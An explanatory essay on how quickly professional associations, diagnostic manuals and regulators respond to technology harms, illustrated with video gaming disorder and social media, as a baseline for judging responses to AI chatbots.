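# How fast professional bodies respond to harms from new technology, and what that record predicts for AI

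## Which bodies respond, and how to measure their delay

When a new product hurts people in ways its makers did not foresee, several kinds of institution are responsible for noticing and responding: associations of doctors and psychologists, the organisations that keep the official lists of diseases, public health agencies, and regulators with legal power over products. Most of their work on a new harm starts after the product has gone on sale, so some delay is unavoidable. That delay has ranged from months to decades.

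Researchers have measured this delay closely for medicines but only patchily for other technologies. The delay matters again because AI chatbots reached the general public in late 2022, and people soon began turning to them for advice and emotional support. Judging whether institutions are reacting slowly or quickly to chatbots requires a comparison with earlier technologies, which is of little use unless everyone picks the dates in the same way.

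### Four kinds of institution

A professional association represents an occupation. The American Psychological Association represents psychologists, and the American Psychiatric Association, which shares the initials APA, represents psychiatrists, who are physicians. The American Academy of Pediatrics represents children's doctors. These associations can advise their members, parents, schools and lawmakers, but they cannot compel them or companies to act. They usually respond with a health advisory, a nonbinding public warning with recommendations. Social Work Today's *AI, Wellness Apps Alone Cannot Solve Mental Health Crisis* describes a typical one, in which the American Psychological Association warned that chatbots and wellness apps lack the evidence and regulation needed to make them safe for people seeking mental health support. No law sets a standard of proof for advisories, and companies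 have no right to appeal them.

Two organisations decide which mental conditions have an official name. The American Psychiatric Association, which is also a professional association, publishes the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM). The World Health Organization (WHO) maintains the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which covers all diseases. An official name doesn't require manufacturers to do anything, but it lets clinicians record the condition and claim payment for treating it, and over time health statistics begin to show how common it is.

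Until recently, the American Psychiatric Association changed the DSM only by revising the whole manual at irregular intervals, so new findings had to wait for the next edition. Under the procedure in the association's *Submit Proposals for Making Changes to DSM-5-TR*, anyone may now propose a change at any time, but a substantial proposal needs data on validity (whether the category picks out a real condition), reliability (whether different clinicians reach the same diagnosis) and clinical usefulness, plus some thought about the harm the change could do. A Steering Committee reviews it, the public comments on proposals with enough evidence, and the association's Board of Trustees decides. According to the association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026), a committee has also proposed a more flexible structure for the manual and a new name, the Diagnostic and Scientific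 Manual.

Member states control the ICD through the World Health Assembly, and scientific societies and individual experts can submit updates, according to WHO's *ICD11 Fact Sheet 2026* (2026). WHO adopted the current edition, ICD-11, in 2019, but countries face no penalty for missing the five-year timetable for putting it into use, as WHO's *ICD-11 Implementation* confirms. The United States still records illness with its own version of the previous edition, which it brought into use in 2015. The *ICD 11 Overview* (2023) from NCVHS, a committee that advises the US government on health statistics, says that version is based on a text from the 1990s. *ICD-11 in 2025*, from the medical billing trade publication RACmonitor, describes the country as still in an "exploratory phase". A disorder can therefore have an official name for years before American doctors have a code for it.

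Public health agencies investigate and warn. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention trace outbreaks, and the Surgeon General, the government's chief medical spokesman, addresses the public. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) describes the Surgeon General's reports as comprehensive scientific reviews by experts. Advisories are shorter, rest on thinner evidence, and are reserved for problems that need immediate attention. TribLive, a Pennsylvania news outlet, noted that advisories rely on an informal review of existing research, and that the May 2026 advisory on children's screen time largely repeated what the paediatricians' academy already recommended. Because an advisory may repeat existing advice, its date may be later than the date on which the agency learned of the harm.

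Of the four kinds of institution, only product regulators can give a company an order. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licenses medicines before sale and keeps its authority over them afterwards. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) lists options of varying severity that drug regulators in general have. They can put a new warning on the label, add a contraindication (a type of patient who must not take the drug), write directly to health professionals, or revoke the licence.

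The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has a wider remit and weaker powers. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2018 legal analysis, *The Consumer Product Safety Act*, the commission covers some 10,000 types of household and recreational goods, but not tobacco, medicines, medical devices, cars, firearms or food. Its surveillance (the routine collection of injury data to detect changes) is good. It draws on reports from dozens of emergency rooms and buys thousands of death certificates a year. Companies must also report a possible serious hazard within 24 hours of learning of it. Acting on the information is harder. Since 1981 Congress has required the commission to defer to voluntary standards, mostly written by industry, unless it can show that they are inadequate. In its first 46 years the commission issued only about 40 mandatory rules and bans, most of them before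 that change. To order a recall, it normally has to hold a hearing, and the company can then go to court, so in practice the commission negotiates with the company.

The Congressional Research Service's examples of consumer products are all physical objects, from cribs to garage door openers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the likelier regulator for software because the law it enforces covers conduct, specifically "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". To be unfair, a practice must cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh (FTC, 2025). The commission can demand documents, testimony and written answers, and it can use similar powers to study an industry without accusing anyone. It can issue a cease-and-desist order after a trial-type hearing, ask a court for an injunction, or write a rule for a whole trade. A rule cannot be the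 commission's first response, because it requires evidence that the practice is prevalent and an opportunity for hearings.

Past speeds may be a poor guide to these two commissions now. When the Congressional Research Service wrote, the president could remove a CPSC member only for neglect of duty or malfeasance. Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge* (2026) reports that President Trump dismissed three members in May 2025, the Supreme Court allowed at-will dismissal of FTC members in June 2026, an appeals court upheld the CPSC dismissals that September, and a judge closed the case on November 30. The CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026) shows that the agency regained a quorum only on September 8, 2026. Consumer Reports' petition *Demand a Stronger Consumer Product Safety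 Commission* (2026), based on the magazine's own investigation, describes the agency as having become smaller and slower, with safety rules stalled or withdrawn. The commission's acting chairman claims record enforcement over the same period.

### Responses from weakest to strongest

The acts open to these institutions differ so much in force that a date means little without the name of the act.

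| Response | Who can make it | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Any of the institutions | Puts a concern on record |
| Health advisory | Professional associations, public health agencies | Warns the public and recommends precautions, without legal force |
| Provisional diagnosis | American Psychiatric Association | Gives researchers shared criteria for a condition that needs more study |
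| Formal diagnosis | American Psychiatric Association, WHO | Lets clinicians record, treat and count the condition officially |
| Binding rule | FDA, CPSC, FTC | Forces companies to change a label, a design or a practice |
| Withdrawal | FDA, CPSC, or the company itself | Takes the product off the market |

This order is only approximate. A formal diagnosis requires far more evidence than an advisory but imposes no obligation on the company whose product causes the condition. Institutions also skip steps. For example, a regulator can remove a crib from sale even if nobody has issued an advisory about cribs. Regulators with similar evidence can also choose different responses. Rawson (2016), in *Drug safety*, describes how regulators in Europe and New Zealand took the diabetes drug rosiglitazone off the market, while those in Australia, Canada and the United States kept it on sale under tight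 restrictions. Counting only withdrawals would miss the second group's response.

Strong acts can also be quick. Under the CPSC's Fast Track programme, a company that volunteers a recall can start it almost at once, without waiting for staff to make a preliminary finding that the product is hazardous. There is no similar shortcut for recognising a diagnosis, because the missing research has to be done first.

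### Detection delay and action delay

Detection delay is the time from a product's launch to the first published report of the harm. Action delay is the time from that report to a stated institutional act, such as an advisory, a diagnosis, a rule or a recall. The two delays have different causes. A long detection delay suggests that nobody was looking or that the harm was hard to see, whereas a long action delay means that institutions waited after the harm was reported, perhaps for good reasons. Onakpoya and colleagues used the same intervals for the withdrawn medicines they studied.

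People who measure delays often use dates other than the ones in these definitions, and the choice can determine the length of the delay they find. In an invented example, a headband that plays low tones to help people sleep goes on sale in 2010. In 2013 an ear doctor publishes a report on three users with permanent ringing in the ears. By 2014 one adult in ten owns a headband. The first controlled study, published in 2016, confirms the harm. An association of ear specialists issues a statement in 2017, a public health agency issues an advisory in 2019, and a regulator sets a binding limit on the volume in 2022.

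| Dates chosen | Detection delay | Action delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, first case report, binding rule | 3 years | 9 years | 12 years |
| Launch, first case report, health advisory | 3 years | 6 years | 9 years |
| Mass use, first good study, first statement | 2 years | 1 year | 3 years |

All three rows are accurate. A critic will say the authorities took twelve years, and the ear specialists will say they spoke up within one year of solid evidence.

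Counting from mass use seems fairer to the institutions, since a harm is hard to notice when hardly anyone owns the product. But the date of mass use depends on the threshold chosen. Counting from that date can also give nonsensical results. The first report on the headband came a year before mass use, so its detection delay would be minus one year.

A good study can take years to appear. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) cites figures for AIDS trials in which the median time from registration to publication was 5.5 years. This included a median of 1.4 years between the end of a trial and the first submission to a journal, and another 0.8 years before publication. Measuring the action delay from the first good study excludes all this time and makes institutions look faster, while measuring it from the first case report counts the time as institutional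 slowness, though no committee caused it. An outsider can check the dates of both launch and first published report. There is no equally natural choice of end point, so the act used must be named every time.

Morris and colleagues reviewed research on a related question, how long medical discoveries take to reach patients, and found that loosely defined dates made delays hard to compare. They found 23 papers but could compare few of them. Three estimates put the delay at 17 years, a figure often repeated in the field, but they measured different parts of the process. One team had added up averages from unrelated studies, including a stage that took from 6 to 13 years. Accounting for that range puts the total between 17 and 23 years. The averages also obscured large differences between treatments. Clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks became standard advice six years after a review of the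 evidence supported them, while doctors used another heart drug, lidocaine, preventively for 25 years with no evidence that it worked.

### Exposure at response

Exposure at response, the number of people already using the product when the institution acts, reflects damage better than the delay in years does. The two measures can rank cases in opposite orders.

Suppose one product gains half a million users a year and the institution acts after twenty years, when 10 million people use it. Another product gains 30 million users a year and the institution acts after three years. The second response is almost seven times as fast, but by then 90 million people have been exposed.

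For a harm that builds up with use, people's total exposure time matters as well as their number. If a product steadily gains *g* users a year, it has *gt* users after *t* years, and they have accumulated *gt*²/2 person-years of use (one person-year is one person using the product for one year). That comes to 100 million person-years for the slow product and 135 million for the fast one. The fast product therefore has nine times as many users but only 35% more person-years of use. The number of users is the better guide if the harm strikes early, and person-years are better if it accumulates.

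Rawson points out that when a drug spreads quickly through a large market, somebody is likely to identify its side effects sooner. Suppose a product causes a harm once in every million person-years of use, and the harm is so rare otherwise that a few cases reveal it. The slow product reaches a million person-years after two years, and the fast product after about three months. If the institution then takes two more years to act in each case, 2 million people are using the slow product when it acts, compared with about 68 million using the fast one. Fast adoption cuts the detection delay by 21 months but still leaves 34 times as many people exposed, because the committees, hearings and studies that precede action don't speed up when sales do.

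### Where the measurements go wrong

*Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) recommends estimating delays, such as the time from infection to first symptoms, by starting from everyone infected in a given period and following them to see when symptoms appear. For products, this would mean starting from every item launched, or every first warning published, in a given span of years, rather than taking the more obvious route of working backwards from well-known recalls, bans and diagnoses to the first warning.

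Working backwards from known harms leaves out false alarms. An association that rightly ignored one for ten years will never appear in a list of delays. Withdrawn medicines are a narrow sample for the same reason, since Onakpoya and colleagues put them at 3 percent of approvals or less in North America. Publication delays distort the record further. In one review that Morris and colleagues discuss, trials that found an effect took four to five years to appear in print, while trials that found nothing took six to eight. If research on harms follows the same pattern, alarming studies will appear some years before reassuring ones, and an institution that waits for both will look slow even when waiting was sensible.

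Hindsight also distorts the date of the first report. For each withdrawn drug, Onakpoya and colleagues searched the literature for the earliest account of the reaction that later led to the withdrawal. This rule is consistent and probably the best available, but it tends to make detection look quick and action look slow, because nothing at the time distinguished that account from the many others that led nowhere. A partial remedy is to record a second date, when an expert body first cited the harm as a real possibility, and see how much the measured delay changes.

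A measure of delay also has to include harms that nobody has acted on yet. Suppose that, of five harms, three drew a response after 2, 3 and 5 years, and two still have none after 8 and 12. The median delay is 3 years for the three finished cases but 5 years for all five, however long the other two take. Charniga and colleagues warn that dropping unfinished cases always makes a delay look shorter than it is. The standard remedy is survival analysis, which counts each unfinished case as lasting at least as long as it has so far. It cannot account for harms that no one has reported, because they never enter the data.

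This problem is worst for recent technologies. The list of withdrawn medicines stops in 2014, so a drug launched in 2010 could appear on it only if it was withdrawn within four years. The newest drugs would therefore show short delays even if regulators had not improved at all. The effect grows when new products arrive at an increasing rate, because recent launches then make up a larger share of the sample. Any early tally of responses to AI will have the same flaw, because it will leave out the slow responses that haven't happened yet.

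When a source gives only calendar years, the measured delay can be off by almost a year in either direction, which matters little for a twenty-year delay but a lot for a short one. An interval from 2010 to 2013 could be just over two years or almost four, and an interval of "one year" could be anything from a few days to nearly two years. Chatbots have been in wide use for only about four years, so dates for them need to be exact to the month. Even then, outsiders may not be able to tell when an official response began. The FTC normally keeps its investigations private until it brings a complaint or announces a settlement, so a delay measured up to that announcement will include months when its lawyers were already at work.

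## Video gaming: from a 1983 report to a diagnosis in 2019

Video games went on sale in the early 1970s, and about ten years later the first papers appeared on people who played so much that the rest of their lives suffered. WHO made gaming disorder an official diagnosis in 2019. The American Psychiatric Association has only listed it as a condition that needs more research.

### From arcade cases to two manuals

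The usual starting point is a 1983 paper by two school counsellors, Soper and Miller, who believed that some students were addicted to video games. According to *A history and overview of videogame addiction* (Griffiths and Pontes, 2020), the signs the counsellors described were compulsive playing, loss of interest in other activities, friendships mainly with other addicts, and symptoms such as the shakes when a student tried to stop. Their paper was arguably the first to refer to video game addiction, but other writers had already described the problem. Ross, Finestone and Lavin had reported three cases of "Space Invaders obsession", and Nilles had written about "computer catatonia" in 1982. Starting from Nilles would add a year to the delays.

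The evidence remained thin into the 1990s. Most papers from the 1980s described a few teenage boys who played arcade machines. In 1989 Shotton studied 127 people who called themselves "hooked" on home games, without otherwise testing for addiction, and found them mostly intelligent, motivated and misunderstood. Researchers in the 1990s mainly surveyed British schoolchildren, using questionnaires adapted from the criteria for pathological gambling. Critics later argued that these questionnaires measured preoccupation with games rather than addiction. The American Psychiatric Association therefore probably had little evidence on gaming to consider for the fourth edition of the DSM, published in 1994.

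In the 2000s, research on gaming addiction shifted to online games. Griffiths and Pontes count about sixty studies between 2000 and 2010, most of them on role-playing games such as EverQuest and World of Warcraft, which many people play together online. Some researchers now used brain scans and sleep recordings as well as questionnaires.

In June 2007 the American Medical Association, which represents doctors of all specialties, considered whether video game addiction should be a formal diagnosis. Its science council wanted the association to "strongly encourage the consideration and inclusion" of the addiction as a disorder in the next DSM, according to TechNewsWorld's *Docs Retreat From 'Video Game Addiction' Diagnosis*. The council estimated that up to 15% of young American players, more than 5 million children, might be addicted. The association's delegates instead adopted a weaker text,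 in which they accepted that overuse could be a problem but called a formal diagnosis premature, according to CBS News' *Obsessive Gaming Not A Disorder, Yet*. They asked for more research and sent the report to the American Psychiatric Association. They also wanted better age ratings and more awareness of the need to limit children's playing, as Elliott (2007) reported in *AMA meeting*.

Stuart Gitlow, who represented addiction specialists at the meeting, said there was "no science to support" a diagnosis. *AMA Cools Video Game Objections* (Susman, 2007) also quotes his objection to "medicalizing something that may prove to be normal behavior". Thomas Allen, a psychiatrist speaking for Maryland's doctors, said that "the research follows rather than precedes recognition that something is a problem". The psychiatrists' association promised to consider the disorder for its next manual "if the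 science warrants it", according to Game Developer, a trade publication.

That manual, DSM-5, came out in 2013. Its working group on addictions had considered gambling, gaming, general internet use, work, shopping, sex and exercise. The group moved gambling into the same chapter as drug and alcohol addiction. Of the others, it judged that only gaming had enough evidence of serious harm to be listed among the conditions for further study, as "internet gaming disorder". *Exploring the prevalence of gaming disorder and Internet gaming disorder* reports that the experts reviewed more than 250 articles.

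WHO began its own work in 2014, after professional groups, academics and clinicians raised concerns, according to its *Inclusion of “gaming disorder” in ICD-11* (2018). *Gaming disorder in the ICD-11* (Musetti, Floros and colleagues, 2025) describes annual meetings in cities including Tokyo, Seoul, Hong Kong and Istanbul, attended by 66 experts from 25 countries under conflict-of-interest rules. Gaming disorder entered the draft of ICD-11 in 2015. WHO released the new edition in mid-2018, the World Health Assembly adopted it on May 25, 2019, and it came into effect in January 2022.

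The DSM has not followed. The American Psychiatric Association's *Gaming and Mental Health* (2026), dated May 28, still lists the disorder among conditions for further research, alongside caffeine use disorder. When the association announced its plans for the next manual in January 2026, it did not mention gaming, but those plans could still shorten the wait. WBHM's *It's the foundation of psychiatric diagnosis* reports that the next DSM will be an online "living document" that the association can update more easily, though there is no strict timetable. Psychiatric Times (2026) reported in June that the work would include adding new disorders.

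### Which start date is fairer

The table gives the delays in calendar years from three possible starting points. Griffiths and Pontes place the move to online gaming in the 2000s, so the second column starts in 2000. The third starts in 2004, when World of Warcraft went on sale.

| Act | From the 1983 paper | From 2000 | From 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Medical Association's policy, 2007 | 24 | 7 | 3 |
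| Provisional listing in DSM-5, 2013 | 30 | 13 | 9 |
| Adoption of ICD-11, 2019 | 36 | 19 | 15 |
| ICD-11 takes effect, 2022 | 39 | 22 | 18 |
| Formal diagnosis in the DSM | None after 43 | None after 26 | None after 22 |

Action delay is measured from the first published report, which favours 1983 as the starting date and gives delays of 30 years to the psychiatrists' criteria and 36 years to WHO's diagnosis. There is a good case for that date, because the signs school counsellors described closely resemble several of the psychiatrists' criteria, and WHO's diagnosis covers offline games too.

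The 1983 report is a poor starting point for judging whether the institutions were negligent. Arcade players had to pay for every game and leave at closing time, while online role-playing games are available all night, with other players waiting. The American Medical Association's council considered such games the most problematic kind. There was also very little usable research before 2000. Counting from that year is fairer, and gives delays of about 13 years to a provisional listing and 19 to a formal diagnosis. Counting from 2004 would be too generous to the institutions, since research on online gaming had begun by then.

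Even the shorter delay was partly due to the publishing timetable. The DSM's fourth and fifth editions were 19 years apart, so a committee convinced in 2005 would still have waited eight years to list the disorder. WHO adopted the diagnosis five years after it started work, so 31 of the 36 years had passed before it began.

Elliott reported that 70% to 90% of under-18s played video games in 2007, so the number of people exposed was already close to its maximum. Later action could still help people who had problems, but it came too late to influence how widely children took up gaming.

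### Two definitions of the disorder

The American Psychiatric Association lists nine proposed symptoms and requires any five of them within a year, while WHO requires three core features together. *Gaming disorder* (Hadinata, Saunders and Stephens, 2026) reproduces WHO's requirements in full, including signs that support a diagnosis but are not necessary for it.

| Feature | DSM-5, internet gaming disorder | ICD-11, gaming disorder |
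|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over gaming | One of nine symptoms (failed attempts to cut down) | Required |
| Gaming displaces other activities | One of nine | Required |
| Continuing despite harm | One of nine | Required |
| Preoccupation with gaming | One of nine | Not listed |
| Withdrawal symptoms | One of nine | Optional sign |
| Tolerance (needing to play more) | One of nine | Optional sign |
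| Deceiving others about gaming | One of nine | Not listed |
| Playing to escape low mood | One of nine | Not listed |
| Risking or losing a job or relationship | One of nine | Can count as impairment |
| Significant distress or impairment | Required | Required |
| Duration | 12 months | Usually 12 months, less in severe cases |

The five-of-nine rule allows 256 combinations of symptoms, and two people can both qualify with only one symptom in common. A player could also qualify with preoccupation, withdrawal, tolerance, deception and escape, without having any of WHO's three core features. *Overview of systematic reviews and meta-analyses on problematic video game use* points out that such variety is typical of DSM diagnoses.

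The more serious problem is that some of the nine symptoms are also common among people who simply love games. Charlton's research, which Griffiths and Pontes discuss, found that preoccupation and tolerance can indicate healthy enthusiasm. Players with and without the disorder also use games to escape bad feelings. WHO's ICD-11 definition avoids much of this problem because it puts more weight on impairment. Musetti and colleagues think it may reduce both false positives and false negatives, though they acknowledge that a higher threshold may miss some people who need help. In an international study, experts rated each criterion and agreed that every core feature of the ICD-11 definition was valid except losing interest in other activities.

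### Why the two bodies disagreed

The DSM working group wanted evidence that problem gaming was a distinct disorder that clinicians could identify consistently. In 2013 researchers had no agreed criteria. Prevalence estimates ranged from 0.5% to 9.9%, partly because some questionnaires counted habits such as going to bed late as symptoms. A provisional listing let the American Psychiatric Association publish one set of criteria and wait for researchers to test it.

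WHO put more weight on what clinicians were seeing. It justified the diagnosis by pointing to years of reported cases in which gaming had caused distress or serious impairment, and called the disorder a "clinically recognizable and clinically significant syndrome". It could do this without settling why those patients had lost control. The lack of ICD codes for internet-related disorders had also limited public funding for treatment, according to informants from the Americas in a 2016 WHO review described in *A Synthesis of Treatment Practices, Facilitations, and Barriers in Treatment* (2026).

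WHO also had newer research to consider, because it adopted its diagnosis six years after DSM-5 came out. A 2017 study in four countries, summarised by the American Psychiatric Association, found that only 0.3% to 1.0% of the general population might qualify under the DSM-5 criteria. That made a diagnosis look safer, because most players would not receive it. But the study found mixed evidence on whether those who might qualify were in worse health than others. A committee mainly concerned with validity could reasonably see that as a reason to keep waiting.

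In 2014 some members of WHO's working group on impulse control disorders suggested that the evidence was insufficient, according to the Royal College of Psychiatrists' *When the fun stops*. A different group, WHO's addiction experts, took up the subject instead. They began with problem use of the internet and electronic devices in general, acknowledged that it needed more research, and then concentrated on gaming as the greatest concern.

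At least one of the doubters later changed her mind. Naomi Fineberg, who co-wrote the 2014 paper, described ICD-11's approach to addictive behaviour as "a welcome sea change" in *Mental, behavioral and neurodevelopmental disorders in the ICD-11*. A reference list from the Fachverband Medienabhängigkeit, a German media addiction association, shows that Fineberg and four of her 2014 co-authors helped write a 2018 article on balancing "validity, utility and public health considerations" in this group of disorders. Co-writing the article doesn't prove that all five had changed their minds, but its title includes considerations well beyond scientific validity.

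### A name for patients or a label for players

Clinicians who supported the diagnosis argued that people were already asking for help and that services needed a name for their condition. *Sharpening the focus on gaming disorder*, an article in WHO's *Bulletin*, lists members of Britain's Royal College of Psychiatrists and the addiction division of the American Psychological Association among those who welcomed WHO's decision. Many of the opponents were media psychologists, who study how people ordinarily use games and other media. In late 2016 a group of scholars protested that the evidence was poor and that researchers disagreed about the symptoms. Others objected that the criteria were too similar to those for gambling and could turn normal youthful behaviour into an illness, as *Who seeks treatment for gaming?* recounts. The games industry also opposed the diagnosis and had an obvious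 commercial motive, but the academic objections don't depend on the industry's.

The hardest disagreement to resolve is whether heavy gaming is a disorder in itself or a way of coping with another one. *The recognition of gaming disorder in China* describes 223 patients who met both the DSM-5 and ICD-11 criteria. At their first psychiatric visit, 59% were diagnosed with a mood disorder and another 18% with bipolar disorder. Only three had a record of internet overuse. Because these figures don't show which problem came first, supporters of the diagnosis can argue that psychiatrists missed the gaming problem in nearly everyone, while critics can argue that they correctly identified the underlying illness.

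Ferguson and colleagues tried to distinguish between the two explanations using data on 3,034 adolescents in Singapore. They concluded that symptoms of problem gaming made more sense as a consequence of other conditions, notably mood disorders and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Hadinata and colleagues note that ADHD medicines reduced gaming time in young people with ADHD, possibly because the ADHD itself improved. This is consistent with gaming being a symptom, at least in those patients. But Hadinata and colleagues also advise family doctors not to diagnose a primary mood disorder too quickly in someone who has an addiction.

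Brain research has not settled the matter. Most of the studies Musetti and colleagues discuss found similarities between gaming disorder and gambling or drug addiction, but food and sex can also produce similar patterns of brain activity. The diagnosis is also unstable. In one study, 60% of those who had it at the start had a different diagnostic status a year later, perhaps because the sample included many mild cases. A condition that often changes within a year may still need treatment, but the changes make it harder to tell a lasting disorder from a temporary problem.

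Critics have asked for more studies of people who seek treatment, because surveys of mostly healthy players rely on self-reports, which can overstate or understate symptoms. This is sensible, but it creates a circular problem. Researchers need clinics to find such patients, clinics need funding, and funding can depend on an official diagnosis. Allen described much the same problem in 2007, and anyone who now proposes a diagnosis of chatbot addiction will face it too. The provisional listing in DSM-5 partly helped by giving researchers common criteria without settling whether the condition was a disorder, but it did not provide funding.

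### What recognition changed

*Public health approaches and policy changes after the inclusion of gaming disorder* lists the expected benefits of WHO's decision as common terminology, better monitoring and more comparable data, and identifies training health workers as a key challenge. Evidence on what has happened since is weak, but it suggests that treatment has changed less than official awareness has.

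The best before-and-after comparison comes from the WHO review of 2016, for which experts in 14 countries described their health systems. It found a lack of specific care for problematic internet use, including gaming, even where the problem was a major health concern. *A Synthesis of Treatment Practices, Facilitations, and Barriers in Treatment* follows six of those countries to 2024:

| Country | Treatment | Other measures |
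|---|---|---|
| Brazil | One outpatient clinic for adults, with a new unit for adolescents | Ban on selling children "loot boxes", purchases with random rewards |
| Canada | No formal national treatment; services vary by province | Research funding and public information |
| China | Too few professionals able to diagnose and treat | Minors may play online for one hour on Fridays, weekends and public holidays |
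| India | Two main clinics and national treatment guidelines, but no comprehensive programme | Training for teachers; a new research centre |
| Malaysia | Four mental health institutions explicitly treat behavioural addictions | Public awareness campaigns |
| Switzerland | Guidelines and training for professionals, but no current national figures on treatment | Prevention within a national addiction strategy |

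Prevention moved faster than care in most of these countries. The strongest measures, China's limit on playing time and Brazil's ban, bind companies and don't depend on a child having a diagnosis. The comparison has serious limits because eight of the original countries dropped out, most of the updates came from the same experts who wrote the first accounts, and few updates included counts of patients or clinics. Without similar countries that lacked the new diagnosis to compare against, nobody can tell how much of the change came from WHO's decision.

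Some services also existed before the diagnosis. The Swiss centre that contributed to the review had worked on behavioural addictions since 2007. In Japan, researchers began compiling a list of specialist facilities in 2015, according to *Evolution of specialist treatment of gaming disorder and internet addiction in Japan*. Clinics can evidently open without an official diagnosis when local demand is strong enough.

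A wider survey found that treatment was still patchy five years after the World Health Assembly's vote. Between July and October 2024, Khojasteh Zonoozi, Schofield and colleagues asked 48 national societies of addiction medicine and psychiatry about treatment for problematic internet use, and 38 replied (*Health response to problematic usage of the internet*). Only one reported nationwide treatment programmes, 17 reported programmes in parts of the country, and 17 reported none. Four countries had professional certification, and 24 societies had no expert training programme. The answers are senior specialists' impressions rather than counts of services, and there is no earlier round to compare them with.

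The survey also covered problems without a diagnosis, which allows a rough test of whether having one matters. Cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured talking treatment, was available for problem gaming according to 74% of the societies. The figure was 79% for problematic social media use and 71% for compulsive online shopping, neither of which has its own diagnosis in ICD-11. If official recognition had greatly expanded this kind of treatment, the figure for gaming should have been clearly higher than the other two. Khojasteh Zonoozi and colleagues suggest that missing diagnoses may partly explain why services are so limited, but these figures give that idea little support. However, therapists can use the same methods for many problems, so the comparison is weaker evidence about specialist clinics or insurance payments.

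American patients have had even less chance to benefit, because their doctors still record diagnoses using a version of the previous ICD, and the DSM lists gaming disorder only provisionally.

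## Social media: from mass use to official warnings and court cases

Neither the DSM nor the ICD includes a disorder of social media use, so institutions have responded with reports, advisories, age limits and lawsuits. The American Psychological Association and the US Surgeon General both issued health advisories in May 2023, 19 years after Facebook's launch. Whether those warnings came too late or went too far depends largely on the harm in question.

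### Nineteen years to a warning

Facebook opened to Harvard students in February 2004 and to anyone aged 13 or over in September 2006. The American Academy of Pediatrics responded fairly early, with a clinical report in March 2011. It warned doctors about cyberbullying, sexting and "Facebook depression", some researchers' name for depression in teenagers who spent a lot of time on social media. It also advised paediatricians to raise the subject with families. Use was already widespread by then, as the academy cited a poll in which more than half of adolescents logged on to a social media site more than once a day.

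The evidence for Facebook depression was thin, and the academy had been too confident about screens before. For years it had recommended no screens for children under two and at most two hours a day for older children. It rewrote this rule entirely in 2016, after a review found too little evidence for specific limits (Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues, *From Social Media to Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

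On August 8, 2018, more than 50 psychologists and other specialists wrote to the president of the American Psychological Association to object to psychologists' role in persuasive design at technology companies. Persuasive design uses behavioural science to keep people on an app, for example by giving out rewards at unpredictable intervals. The group argued that using it on children without their parents' knowledge went against the association's own ethical principles. They asked the association to call for disclosure of these techniques, condemn psychologists' part in them and teach parents about the harms of overuse.

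The letter's evidence on mental health was mostly correlational, but its ethical complaint didn't depend on that evidence. An association can judge its members' conduct without waiting for population-wide studies. The association's advisory on social media came four years and nine months after the letter, and a fuller report on features such as endless scrolling followed in April 2024. Neither focused on psychologists' own work for the companies.

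British medical bodies looked at much the same research in 2019 and 2020 and drew different practical conclusions. In January 2019 the Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health declined to set time limits because the evidence was too weak, and suggested that families ask whether screens were interfering with sleep or family life. A month later the UK's chief medical officers also found no proof that social media caused mental health problems, but recommended precautions such as keeping phones out of bedrooms at night. In January 2020 the Royal College of Psychiatrists focused on the missing evidence and wanted the government to make companies share their data with independent researchers and help pay for the research.

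Two American advisories in May 2023 differed in tone. On May 9 the American Psychological Association advised that social media was not inherently good or bad for young people, and recommended that adults supervise younger adolescents and watch for signs of problematic use. On May 23 the Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, warned that nobody could yet conclude that social media was safe enough for children, and called on companies and lawmakers to act.

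| Date | Event | Time since Facebook's launch | Time since Instagram's launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2011 | American Academy of Pediatrics' report | 7 years 1 month | 5 months |
| August 2018 | Letter to the psychologists' association | 14 years 6 months | 7 years 10 months |
| January 2019 | UK paediatricians' guidance | 14 years 11 months | 8 years 3 months |
| January 2020 | UK psychiatrists' report | 15 years 11 months | 9 years 3 months |
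| September 2021 | Leak of Facebook's internal research | 17 years 7 months | 10 years 11 months |
| May 2023 | US psychologists' and Surgeon General's advisories | 19 years 3 months | 12 years 7 months |
| December 2025 | Australia's age limit takes effect | 21 years 10 months | 15 years 2 months |
| March 2026 | Jury verdicts in New Mexico and Los Angeles | 22 years 1 month | 15 years 5 months |
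| June 2026 | US psychiatrists' resource document | 22 years 4 months | 15 years 8 months |
| August 2026 | Meta's settlement with US states | 22 years 6 months | 15 years 10 months |

Instagram's launch in October 2010 is a better starting point than Facebook's for most current complaints, because Facebook began as a website for college students and the complaints are mainly about teenagers scrolling through pictures and videos on their phones. If the paediatricians' 2011 report was the first published report of harm, the action delay for the American advisories was about 12 years, though papers on cyberbullying are older. The 2011 report could itself count as the first advisory, since it warned of harms and made recommendations. The first official response would then have come seven years after Facebook's launch, and only the later bodies would have taken 19 years.

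Almost every American teenager was using social media by 2023. *Social Media Use in Youth* (Velez, Rached and colleagues, 2026) puts the share who use at least one platform daily at about 97%. As with gaming, the warning came after most of them had already started.

### What Facebook's own research showed

In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal began publishing internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had copied. They included research on Instagram, which the company owns. In a 2019 slide, the company's researchers told colleagues that Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. *The Case Against Social Media* (2026), published in the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt's newsletter After Babel, notes that another 20% said Instagram made these problems better.

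The one-in-three figure covered only girls who already had body image problems, though people often quote it as if it applied to all girls. It recorded what those girls blamed rather than a measured effect. Another internal survey, by the former engineering director Arturo Béjar, is easier to interpret because respondents reported events. Of Instagram users aged 13 to 15, 13% said they had received unwanted sexual advances on the app in the previous week, and 10.8% said someone had bullied them.

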